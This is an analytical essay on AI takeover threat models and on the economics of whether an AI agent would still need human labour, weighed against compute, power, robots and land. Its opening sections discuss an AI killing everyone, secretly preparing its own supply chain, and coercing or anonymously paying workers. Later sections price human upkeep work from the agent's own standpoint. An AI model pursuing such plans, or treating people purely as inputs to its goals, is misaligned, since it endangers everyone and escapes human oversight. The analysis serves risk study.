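Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warns that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died suddenly in a world like today's, nobody would run the power plants, make replacement parts or build new GPUs, and the AI would soon stop running too.

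AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do these jobs, but says that it couldn't be confident without trying them. Having robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't guarantee success, because most people have good hands and still can't do most skilled jobs. An AI that killed everyone before trying the jobs would be relying on untested skills to keep itself running.

The AI could test its own semiconductor production and electric grid before relying on them, but people would notice this much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its aims. That makes it harder for the AI to prepare in secret. The argument is weaker if companies openly hand these jobs to AI because doing so is profitable, since the AI would then get its practice with everybody's approval.

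Another objection is that the AI could enslave the necessary workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people worldwide, which is much harder than winning over a few chosen people. However, employers already get this cooperation by paying wages. An agent with enough money could keep buying the same work, and most of the workers might never know who the customer was.

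The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone, but admits this is still possible because some humans commit murder-suicide. The objection fails for an agent with a fixed goal that requires it to keep working, but holds if the agent has a deadline and can finish before the power goes out.

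A reader complained in a comment that the article never works through the problem from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks partial solutions. That seems right. The argument gives the AI a strong reason not to kill everyone before it can replace them, but covers much less of what it would do afterwards. It also leaves out ways the AI could take control while keeping the workers alive. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for important physical tasks.

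### The case for a minimal supply chain

The opposing case starts with everyone dead and one AI, as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with only a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The AI can copy itself whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel. The robots can also repair each other and build new robots from scrap. Supporters point out that solar panels can last 30 years and that the world already holds huge numbers of chips, in homes as well as data centres. The AI would have every reason to keep its chips clean and cool, and it wouldn't need to make new ones for a long time.

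An advanced AI might be able to make new chips without today's chip industry. Factories now print the finest chips using very complex machines and extreme ultraviolet light. A much simpler machine can draw even finer patterns with an electron beam, but very slowly. No company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these slow machines, because the chips would cost too much, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might do so.

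Defenders of the suicide argument reply that the civilisation that made the robots, panels and chips has just collapsed, and that the grid would fail within days and all power within about two weeks. The two-week figure comes from posts in online discussion groups, not an engineering study, and it doesn't apply to an AI with its own solar panels. When the dispute turned to off-grid panels, the defender of the dependence argument conceded that an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

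A chip that draws one kilowatt needs about twelve 400-watt solar panels rather than one, plus a battery for the night. The chip uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day, and each panel supplies two if it gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun. A robot could plausibly collect the panels from a few roofs, though many home systems switch off when the grid fails and would need rewiring. The cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 1.2 million panels for the chips alone.

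So the two sides are mostly imagining different AIs. The suicide argument needs an AI that:

- requires a large data centre and a working grid
- has no robots able to keep them running
- has made no secret preparations
- cares about what happens after the power fails

The salvage argument holds only if one or a few chips can run an AI with human-level ability, robots can repair each other and salvage parts, and the stock of chips lasts until the AI can make more.

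The last of these premises is fairly plausible if the first two hold. Starting with 100 million salvaged chips and losing 9% a year, the AI would still have about 900,000 after 50 years. Old chips may well fail faster, and salvaging them would take resources, but the margin is large. The robots are more doubtful. Students have built cheap remote-controlled robots that can vacuum and cook a meal, but it would be harder for robots to repair their own motors with scavenged parts for decades.

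### How many people today's AI systems need

If an agent can't yet replace everyone, it matters how many people it needs. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but says explicitly that she doesn't know the number. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees with the guess, but neither offers a calculation.

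Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of people needed could fall. Cotra asks Lee to imagine a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, with cameras on their heads and an AI giving them instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people. Cotra clarifies that millions of robots would do most of the work and only thousands of humans would fill the gaps, but Lee still says that wouldn't be enough.

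Lee's main reason is geography. Even if a robot can do 99% of a job, a person has to be there for the other 1%, and the jobs are spread across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine. Lee says the AI might need millions of people, or tens or hundreds of millions.

Suppose 10,000 sites each need a person for 1% of the time. That is the work of 100 full-time employees, but if every site needs someone on call at all times, it takes at least 10,000 people. Instructions through an earpiece could replace their training, but they would still have to be there. If the remaining work could wait for a travelling crew, or if engineers could redesign the sites so that faults were rarer, Cotra's figure of thousands of people would look more realistic.

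Counting the workers AI depends on is also difficult because the same miner may supply copper for data centres, cars and kitchen taps. The total is very large if we count every such miner, and much smaller if we count only the hours that go into AI. Neither figure shows how many people an agent would need if it could reorganise production around itself.

To settle the matter, Cotra wants someone to map the whole system, from power plants to chip factories, and track how many people it needs over time. She thinks the difference between a million people and a thousand is crucial, because an AI could coerce a few hundred or a few thousand people, or find that many willing to help it. The nearest later attempt is *AI industrial takeoff*, a forum post that uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. But it starts from an economy where AI has already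 replaced human labour and calculates how fast that economy could grow, so it doesn't estimate how many people the system needs. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions of people and Lee's wider range remain guesses.

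## Pricing human work against the agent's own resources

Nobody knows how many people an agent would need, but we can work out how much it would pay for one more hour of their work. The agent should hire humans for upkeep when the total cost is lower than the cost of doing the work itself, with both valued at shadow prices. The total includes pay and the costs of finding someone, giving instructions, checking the result and waiting.

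### The full cost of a repair

Suppose a memory module fails and stops a server with eight GPUs. The agent is short of compute, and each GPU-hour yields 10 designs. A dollar rents half a GPU-hour, so it is worth 5 designs. The agent can call a technician or use its own robot:

| Cost | Technician | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pay ($60), or power and wear ($50) | 300 designs | 250 designs |
| Finding and instructing the technician (3 GPU-hours), or steering the robot (25 GPU-hours) | 30 | 250 |
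| Checking the repair (1 GPU-hour) | 10 | 10 |
| Idle server (2 hours, or 1 hour) | 160 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 590 |

Hiring the technician leaves the agent with 90 more designs than using the robot, so the agent should buy the repair and would pay up to $78 for it. If the technician took four hours instead of two, the agent would lose 320 designs while the server sat idle, and using the robot would be better. Ordinary data centre repairs often take days, so an agent short of compute has good reason to keep a technician on site.

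The agent should also consider leaving the server broken. A working server makes 80 designs an hour, so calling the technician is worthwhile only if the agent would use the repaired server for more than about six hours.

### What a person's work is worth in compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

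For each kind of work, the model has a simple equation:

X = L + Q/α

X is the total amount of that work, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. α is infinite for work that only people can do. Restrepo suggests counting energy and compute as one resource for physical work such as repairs.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to grow along with output or its price rises without limit, while supplementary work can stay the same as output grows without becoming ever more expensive. He lists maintaining infrastructure as a likely bottleneck, along with producing energy and delivering goods, because it is hard to imagine an economy that keeps growing without them. His examples of supplementary work include literature, hospitality and customer support. Upkeep is a bottleneck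 for an agent that wants to run more racks, since every rack needs some.

Suppose each design takes one unit of compute and one repair. The agent has 1,000 units of compute a day, and 50 technicians can each do one repair a day. Without robots to do repairs, the agent makes 50 designs a day and leaves 950 units of compute idle. Another technician would let it make one more design a day, while more compute would add nothing.

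Now suppose the agent gets robots that can do a repair using 4 units of compute. A design takes 5 units if machines do everything, and each technician saves the agent 4 units. The agent has the equivalent of 1,000 + 50 × 4 = 1,200 units, which is enough for 240 designs. Another technician would add 4/5 = 0.8 designs.

The 4 units are the technician's compute-equivalent units (CEU), Restrepo's measure of a human skill, which is the compute needed to reproduce the work done with it. If people can use a skill for several tasks, he counts the one that would take the most compute, because using the skill there saves the most compute. A technician who can also write reports that would take the agent 1 unit each should therefore stick to repairs.

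Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, output in the model tends towards:

Y = A(Q + sum of CEU × H) + N

Y is total output, A is the output from one more unit of compute, and H is the number of people with each skill. N is the contribution of people whose most valuable work is supplementary and left to humans. In the example, A is 0.2 and N is zero. N would probably be small for any agent with a fixed goal, because Restrepo's measure of output includes whatever consumers enjoy, such as hospitality, which an agent that only wants designs has no use for.

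In a competitive market, people whose skills compete with compute earn A × CEU, the value of the compute they save. If technicians asked for more than 0.8 designs per repair, the agent would use robots instead, and if they earned less, another employer could profit by offering more. People who do the remaining supplementary work earn less than A × CEU, since employers would use compute instead if wages rose that far.

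This depends on there being other employers. A single agent that bought all the repairs could pay as little as the technicians would accept, so A × CEU is the most it would pay, and the actual wage may be much lower. That maximum also falls as robots improve. If a robot needed only 0.5 units of compute per repair, the agent would make 683 designs, but another technician would add only 0.33 of a design.

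### Why a large AI sector does its own repairs

People often take David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to mean that AI would leave some essential work entirely to humans. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026), for example, argues that scarce compute forces machines to specialise, leaving people to concentrate on judgement and physical presence.

Restrepo's model has a different outcome because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. With only 50 units of compute, the agent in the example should use all of it on designs and leave all 50 repairs to the technicians. With 1,000 units, it does 190 of the 240 repairs itself, and with 10,000 units it does 1,990 of 2,040. The technicians are as good at repairs as before, but the 50 of them can do only 50 repairs.

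Restrepo points out that only one country has to specialise in Ricardo's original example. A large enough country produces both goods, and its own costs then determine their relative price. Here the technicians specialise in repairs, and the agent both makes designs and does repairs.

The technicians still have work, and each is still worth 0.8 designs a day, but the agent depends on them much less. Without robots, losing all 50 technicians would stop production. With robots and 1,000 units of compute, losing them would cut output by 17%, and with 10,000 units by only 2%, so an agent at that stage could survive without them. Restrepo's title refers to this reduced dependence. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but his AGI economy would barely be affected.

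### Objections to the model

In *Discussion* (2025), the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian respond to Restrepo and question several of his assumptions, including that enough compute can always replace a person. They point to athletes, whose work is valuable partly because a human does it. But they add that output could still grow without limit even if AI could do only some of the work, as long as that was enough to keep the economy expanding. The objection offers technicians little protection, because an agent whose goal is to obtain designs has no reason to care whether a human or a robot fits a memory module.

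A more serious objection for an agent on real hardware is that labour and compute aren't the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues note that rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI. For Restrepo's results to hold again, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. In the example, more compute always means more designs, but an agent that ran out of power or copper would have to stop expanding. A technician would then be worth more or less depending on how much of the scarce resource the robots used.

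They also question whether compute will keep growing as the model assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have limits too. If progress in both slowed, building more compute might stop being worthwhile before machines had taken over all the bottleneck work.

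People may keep doing some work that machines can already do because hiring them is cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that hiring people for some visual tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. That seems plausible only for tasks that are extremely expensive to automate, since ten years of halving would cut the cost about a thousandfold. Some repairs may be that expensive to automate, such as fixing a rare fault in a cramped space, which would need a purpose-built robot.

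Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would receive the full value of their work. The owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how society divides income. Restrepo's wage formula assumes that this doesn't happen and that every worker can choose between competing employers.

### While compute is scarce

An agent that knows how to automate a repair may not have enough compute to do it. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This comparison is very rough, because the figure for computers comes from a 2023 estimate and a program may not need a brain's worth of calculation to do a person's job. But it shows how compute could be much scarcer than labour even after AI had learned to do the work.

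Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens after a breakthrough makes a group of tasks possible to automate. They assume that owners can't move equipment built for one task to another, so people keep doing the tasks until someone builds the compute. At first, people and machines do the same tasks side by side, and wages fall as compute accumulates. Once there is enough compute to do those tasks without people, everyone moves to the tasks that only humans can do, and wages rise again. The extra returns from compute then shrink until it earns no more than other equipment.

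For upkeep, this means the price of human work could fall and then recover while the agent builds up its chips. It can recover only if some tasks still need people. With full automation, wages in the model fall to the level of the return on capital.

Wages can fall that far even earlier if too many people compete for the remaining work. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. They reach the bottom when machines can do 91% of tasks, even though the other 9% still need people. Technicians were worth more to the rack site after partial automation only because it had so few of them. If millions of displaced workers could do the same repairs, the agent would not need to pay that much.

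Restrepo also finds that scarce compute makes the change more gradual. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute, and workers have time to move to others. If compute is plentiful but the software isn't ready, a breakthrough in the last task that a skill is good for can cut wages at once. In the example with 1,000 units of compute, the arrival of robots immediately reduced a technician's value from 1 design to 0.8.

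### Working beside stronger AI

People may remain cost-effective even when AI is better at every task. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this with an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. The coordinators are poor at both but help teams work together. Because a firm needs both coding and writing, a coder alone scores only 1.8 overall, while an equal mix of coders and writers scores 5.

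Before firms have AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41. Firms then get an AI that matches the average person working alone, and they can run unlimited copies at a cost of 1 each. All 14 people keep their jobs, because mixed teams are still better than teams of identical copies, but pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators. When the AI becomes better than every human at both coding and writing, pay falls further, to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators.

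People accept these wages because being out of work is worth only 0.25 to them, and firms hire them because they cost less than half as much as a copy of the AI. Imas and colleagues find that coders and writers can keep some work even when the AI is also better than everyone at coordination, though the coordinators lose their jobs. Their result covers only AI that has just reached that level, and they do not consider how employment changes as it improves further.

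The result also depends on how little people will work for. In another version, staying out of work is worth 1 to each person, the same as the cost of running a copy of the AI. The AI scores only 4 for both coding and writing, but gradually gets better at coordination. All 12 coders and writers have jobs at first, then all lose them at once when AI teams become cheaper than human ones. Each member of the best human team makes about 13.8 units of output, so if a copy costs the same as a person, it only has to make more than that. If people cost a quarter as much, a copy would have to make more than about 55.

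The model describes firms competing to sell software, so its numbers don't apply directly to a single agent hiring technicians, but its lesson about costs still applies. An agent might hire a slow technician who costs very little, but use a robot rather than hire an excellent technician who costs too much.

### When a wage is too low to live on

Better robots can reduce the value of human work below what a worker needs to live on, which ends the trade without any use of force. If a technician needs the equivalent of 0.5 designs a day to live, the agent can pay enough while a repair is worth 0.8 designs, but not once robots reduce the repair's value to 0.33. The technician could then take the job only with other income, such as savings or government support.

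Restrepo argues that total wages wouldn't fall below their level before AGI, because a representative group of workers could leave the AGI economy and produce what they did before. In a competitive market, their work would therefore be worth at least as much inside the AGI economy as outside it. However, he admits that this fails if the workers need other scarce resources that are also in demand in the AGI economy. A group that couldn't afford land or electricity couldn't go back to producing what it did before. The argument also applies only to total wages, so some workers could still end up much poorer.

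Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how a fixed supply of land could push wages down. It uses a standard equation for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. AGI counts as labour because the article assumes that it can do any human job. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of s⁻ᶜ. For example, if c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves wages.

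Better technology could outweigh this for years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but Epoch AI expects technological progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. AI systems could also make food more expensive by taking land and energy from farming, so the wage needed for subsistence might rise while actual wages fell. The author's personal guess, which the equation can't confirm, is that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

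Horses are the usual historical example. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1966 to warn about technology's effect on workers. Horses were still essential for farming, transport and war in 1910, but by 1960 machines had replaced them and the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how tractors spread in American farming, describes a long period in which farms used both horses and tractors.

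A horse presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but its work had to cover the cost of keeping it. A comment on the same essay about horses suggests that food was a smaller problem than the rest of a horse's upkeep. Tractors made feed cheaper, but a farmer still had to pay for shelter and vets and spend time looking after the animal. If that is right, horses disappeared from farms partly because they needed too much care.

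*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with anyone, because they couldn't refuse. This is a good reason not to treat the horse example as a failed trade, but people who are free to refuse can still have wages too low to live on.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to critics who cited the fate of horses against his view that AGI wouldn't make human labour worthless. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons why people might do better than horses. Engines could replace horses completely, but AI may not be a perfect substitute for people. People can also use new technology to become more productive. And humans will own the AI and spend some of the profits on things other humans make.

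The last reason is strong in an economy that people control, but it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps its profits and spends them on designs. The second reason is more useful, because an AI could tell an untrained person how to do a difficult repair, which a farmer could never do with a horse. But if the agent can give the same help to a robot, the person's advantage may not last.

### When dealing with people costs too much

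Trade can also fail even when people would work for very little, because the agent has to organise and check their work. Grace's ants are an extreme case, since they would work for little but can't take instructions. She says even a very simple deal with them would help both sides. For example, if we could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house, we wouldn't have to kill them.

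One reply to Grace is that ants aren't intelligent enough to follow instructions flexibly, and people might have the same problem with a much more advanced AI. She expects useful trade wouldn't require us to understand everything the AI does, which seems right for most upkeep. A technician can replace a filter without knowing what the servers are calculating. But communication alone wouldn't keep the technician employed if a robot could do the job for less.

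In the comments on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one reader compares human workers to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. The toddler might work for free, but an adult would have to watch, fix mistakes and wait longer to eat. The reader argues that human work could have negative value to an advanced AI for the same reasons. Another reader replies that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't cover this, and that what matters is what else the AI could do with its time. The decision rule covers both points because it includes the time the agent spends supervising and the damage a worker might do.

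In the earlier repair example, suppose the technician works for free but knocks a cable loose on one visit in ten, which stops nine servers for ten hours. The agent loses 7,200 designs in each accident, or an average of 720 per visit. It loses another 200 per visit by finding and instructing the technician, checking the repair and waiting, for a total of 920. Using the robot would lose it 590, so the agent should refuse the free help.

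Most of these costs would be lower for routine work. If the agent hires the same technician for 100 repairs, it can spread the cost of finding and training them across all 100. It could also pay a maintenance company to manage the technicians, much as the coordinators in *Organizing Intelligence* make other workers more productive. The costs of checking and accidents are harder to reduce, because any of the 100 repairs could still go wrong.

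## How the answer changes with the scarce resource

An hour of a technician's work can be well worth buying for an agent short of chips but worthless to one short of electricity. Suppose a board fails in a server with eight GPUs, and the agent has to decide whether a human or a machine should swap it out. We can price this job in four cases that differ only in which resource is scarce.

A technician on site takes an hour and charges $60, the pay assumed in the earlier repair example. Suppose the robot is slower than in that example and takes five hours, since Epoch AI reports that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that a humanoid robot will initially cost about $100,000. If it lasts five years and works 20 hours a day, that comes to $2.74 an hour, or about $14 for the job.

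A GPU-hour again costs $2, close to what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Its fleet grew that year from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) If an average of about a million ran all year, OpenAI paid roughly $1.75 an hour for each. GPU-hour prices have since risen by about 30%.

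Those 1.7 million H100-equivalents had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power, or about 1.1 kW each, including cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, 1.9 GW could supply about 1.5 million average American homes. One such home therefore uses only slightly more electricity than one H100-equivalent.

### When compute is scarce

The biggest unknown is how much compute it takes to steer the robot. An H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Restrepo's estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so matching one person would take 5 to 500 H100s. If steering the robot takes that much compute for five hours, it uses 25 to 2,500 GPU-hours.

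| Cost in GPU-hours | Technician | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, or wear on the robot | 30 | 7 |
| Instructions, or steering | 3 | 25 to 2,500 |
| Idle server | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 41 | 72 to 2,547 |

If the repaired server runs for another month, it provides 5,760 GPU-hours, so the repair is clearly worth buying. The agent would pay the technician up to about $120 before using the robot became cheaper, or up to about $5,000 if steering the robot takes the amount of compute at the top of the range.

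This reverses if compute becomes cheap enough, because the $60 spent on the technician would buy more GPU-hours. The robot becomes the better choice once a GPU-hour costs less than about 86 cents, or less than 2 cents at the top of the range. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Rental prices rose this year, but if they fell at that rate, they would reach the 86-cent threshold in about 3 years and the 2-cent threshold in about 18.

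The world's total compute has also grown a lot since the 2023 estimate behind Restrepo's comparison with 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. By the same arithmetic, those 16 million match 32,000 to 3.2 million brains.

The stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million and the stock would reach 53 million, or roughly 100,000 to 10 million brains. That is about a hundred times Restrepo's starting figure, though some of the increase may come from counting less precise operations.

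Matching the brains of all 8 billion people alive today would still take 750 to 75,000 times as much compute, which is 7 to 12 years of growth at 2.5 times a year. Even the low end would need about 45 terawatts with today's chips, more than ten times the world's electricity supply, so either chips have to become far more efficient or the growth has to slow. Epoch AI already sees some signs of slowing, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

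Compute is scarce in late 2026, largely because memory is scarce. AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, the main type of working memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. That implies prices were about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

More memory factories are coming, but slowly. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast that DRAM capacity will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, and SK Hynix, one of the three big producers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. AI data centres have so far been able to take memory that would have gone into phones, laptops and games consoles. But Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* says they will use about 70% of this year's DRAM, so not much is left to take. Even if they took all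 the DRAM made in 2028, they would get only about 2.1 times as much as now. If compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would be 6.3 times as high by then, so each unit of compute would have a third of the memory it has now.

The shortage makes repairs more valuable. According to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, the contract price of a 2-gigabyte memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A 64-gigabyte module holds at least 32 of these chips, so its chips now cost about $1,500, up from $280. A technician who pulls a working module out of a dead server saves the agent 25 times the $60 fee. But the memory industry has often swung from shortage to glut, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity later, when the agent might throw the module away instead.

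### When power is scarce

Now suppose the site has more chips than its grid connection can power. As before, the repair adds nothing if identical chips are idle, because they can use the broken server's 9 kW.

The repair does have value if the spare chips are older and do, say, half as much calculation per kilowatt-hour as the broken server did. Repairing the server would then let the agent do twice as much calculation with the same 9 kW, which is as useful as getting another 9 kW for the old chips.

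The technician uses very little power in return. An average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. If the technician does eight one-hour jobs a day, each job accounts for about 4 kWh of that, and the agent uses another 3 kWh to give instructions. The repair therefore makes up for the energy it uses within an hour. Steering the robot instead would take 28 to 2,800 kWh, not counting its motors.

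When power is the scarce resource, people do well because their brains use so little of it. A whole human body runs on about 100 watts, while the 5 to 500 GPUs that might match its brain draw roughly 6,000 to 560,000 watts. That advantage will shrink as chips improve.

The case for trade is even stronger over a month. At the rack site described earlier, each 100 kW rack needed 2 technician-hours a month, so one technician working 160 hours kept 80 racks running, a load of 8 MW. The technician's home used less than a six-thousandth of that. Even if everything else the technician bought used ten times as much energy as the home, the total would be under 0.2% of the load. An agent short of power would gain almost none by cutting off its technicians' electricity, and could lose the 8 MW of computing that each one maintains.

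So far, power shortages have been mostly local. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that the International Energy Agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for less than a tenth of the growth in global electricity demand this decade. But data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and in 2022 the Irish grid operator froze new projects unless they could generate their own power. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules.

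These limits hadn't stopped the largest buyers by the end of 2025. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025. It could do this partly because a company that is refused a grid connection in one country can build in another. How long that will work is uncertain, because the highest published forecast of data centre demand in 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest, according to Van de Graaf.

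People build the plants, lines and transformers that expand the power supply, and they also decide who may connect to the grid. A robot can't replace the official who grants a connection permit, and in Ireland such a permit could have been worth more to an AI agent than a hundred repairs.

### When physical work is scarce

Suppose next that the site has spare chips and power but too few technicians, and no robot that can do the job. The repaired server would provide 5,760 GPU-hours over the next month. At $2 each, those hours are worth $11,520, so the agent would pay up to that amount for one hour of a technician's work.

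The price is so high because the technician's labor is the only thing limiting the agent. When compute was scarce, the technician could charge no more than the robot would have cost. Here, the server stays down unless the technician repairs it. The price would be even higher if the technician could fix a more valuable machine in the same hour.

An agent in this position can't easily solve the problem by buying robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing.

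Even if all the humanoid robots made in 2025 could do repairs, they would replace only about 8,000 technicians. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a fifth of human speed does four hours of human work, or half a technician's day.

The first obstacle to making many more humanoid robots is a part called a reducer, which sits between a motor and a joint and lowers speed to increase force. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière price needs six planetary reducers and four of another kind. Factories make about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, respectively, enough for 500,000 robots if no one else bought any. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so this limit could rise quickly. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

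New robot factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. If each humanoid did half the work of a technician, a year's output could do the work of 5 million people. The most valuable human work to an agent short of labour may therefore be building the robots that replace human workers. These staffing figures leave out the people who make the parts, but the gain would be large even if they outnumbered the factory workers several times over.

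Robots should also become cheaper as factories make more of them. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so a $100,000 robot would fall below $10,000 after about ten doublings. He estimates that a robot at that price would cost less than $1 an hour to run. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently fallen much faster, by 40% a year. However, lower prices don't help an agent that can't buy robots because they are sold out.

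An AI could get more human work sooner by directing people who aren't trained technicians. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to be the first phase of a rapid industrial expansion, before robots do most of the work. An AI could guide a shop assistant through replacing a server board, though probably not through repairing a high-voltage transformer, so a shortage of electricians could outlast a shortage of people who can swap server parts.

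Physical work is probably the limiting resource at some sites in late 2026, but it is hard to say whether it is for the world as a whole, because people can't move between jobs and places as easily as memory chips can. A region with a dozen data centres under construction can run out of electricians while a city a few hundred kilometres away has enough.

### When land, sunlight and materials are scarce

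In the first three cases, feeding the technician didn't reduce the agent's supply of power or chips, because a wheat field wasn't providing either. If the agent can cover the field with solar panels, growing wheat there uses land that could supply power.

Suppose feeding the technician takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, roughly the world's cropland per person. Each square metre gets about 116 watts of sunlight on average, the figure used earlier, and solar panels might turn a fifth of that into electricity. The field could then supply about 46 kW, enough for 41 GPUs.

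The technician eats all day but works for eight hours, so an hour's work uses three hours of the field's potential output, or 139 kWh. The technician's electricity at home and the agent's instructions bring the total to about 146 kWh. Steering the robot still takes 28 to 2,800 kWh, so either the technician or the robot could be the better choice. The agent would rather have the field than the technician's work if it could steer the robot with fewer than about 26 GPUs, leaving out the cost of the panels and the robot's own power.

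If no robot could do the job, the agent would still want to feed the technician, because the field's 46 kW is only 0.6% of the 8 MW that the technician keeps running. But feeding a person who does no upkeep takes the same amount of land, and the agent gets nothing in return.

In 2026, though, land is rarely the limiting factor for a data centre, according to Van de Graaf. A planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi covers only 10 square miles. But it would use about 190 watts per square metre, more than the average sunlight in the example above, so running a campus like this on solar power would take far more land than its buildings do. Water is a more immediate source of conflict, because companies have put two-thirds of new American data centres since 2022 in places where it is already scarce.

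An agent could run short of gallium, a metal used in some chips, even with plenty in the ground. By 2030, data centres could account for more than a tenth of gallium demand. They could also use more than 500,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year, up to about 2% of world demand for each. People can mine or recycle more of these materials, but China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and it restricted gallium exports in 2023.

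Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why the kind of resource that is scarce matters so much for wages. A reproducible factor is something the economy can make more of, such as machines. An irreproducible factor, such as land, has a fixed supply. He describes three periods with three equations for output:

- before industry: Y = A × F(T, L)
- the industrial age: Y = A × F(K, L)
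- after AGI: Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is technology, T is land, L is human labour, K is capital, M is machines that can do any human work, and F is the function that combines the inputs. Before industrialisation, the amount of land was fixed, but the population could grow. It grew until an extra worker produced only enough to live on, and land was the most valuable input. In the industrial age, people could make machines much faster than the population grew, so labour became scarce and its average return rose to about 20 times what a worker needed to live.

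After AGI, machines can replace workers and factories can make more machines, so labour is no longer especially scarce. Korinek leaves land out of his third equation and concludes that no fixed factor then limits output. That seems reasonable for a while, but if machines kept multiplying until they ran short of land or energy, land would matter again, as in Epoch AI's model of falling wages.

The economy would then look like a pre-industrial one, with machines added to the population. More machines would be worth building until the last one produced only enough to cover its own electricity and parts. If a person needed more land than a machine that did the same work, the value of human work would fall below what a person needs to survive.

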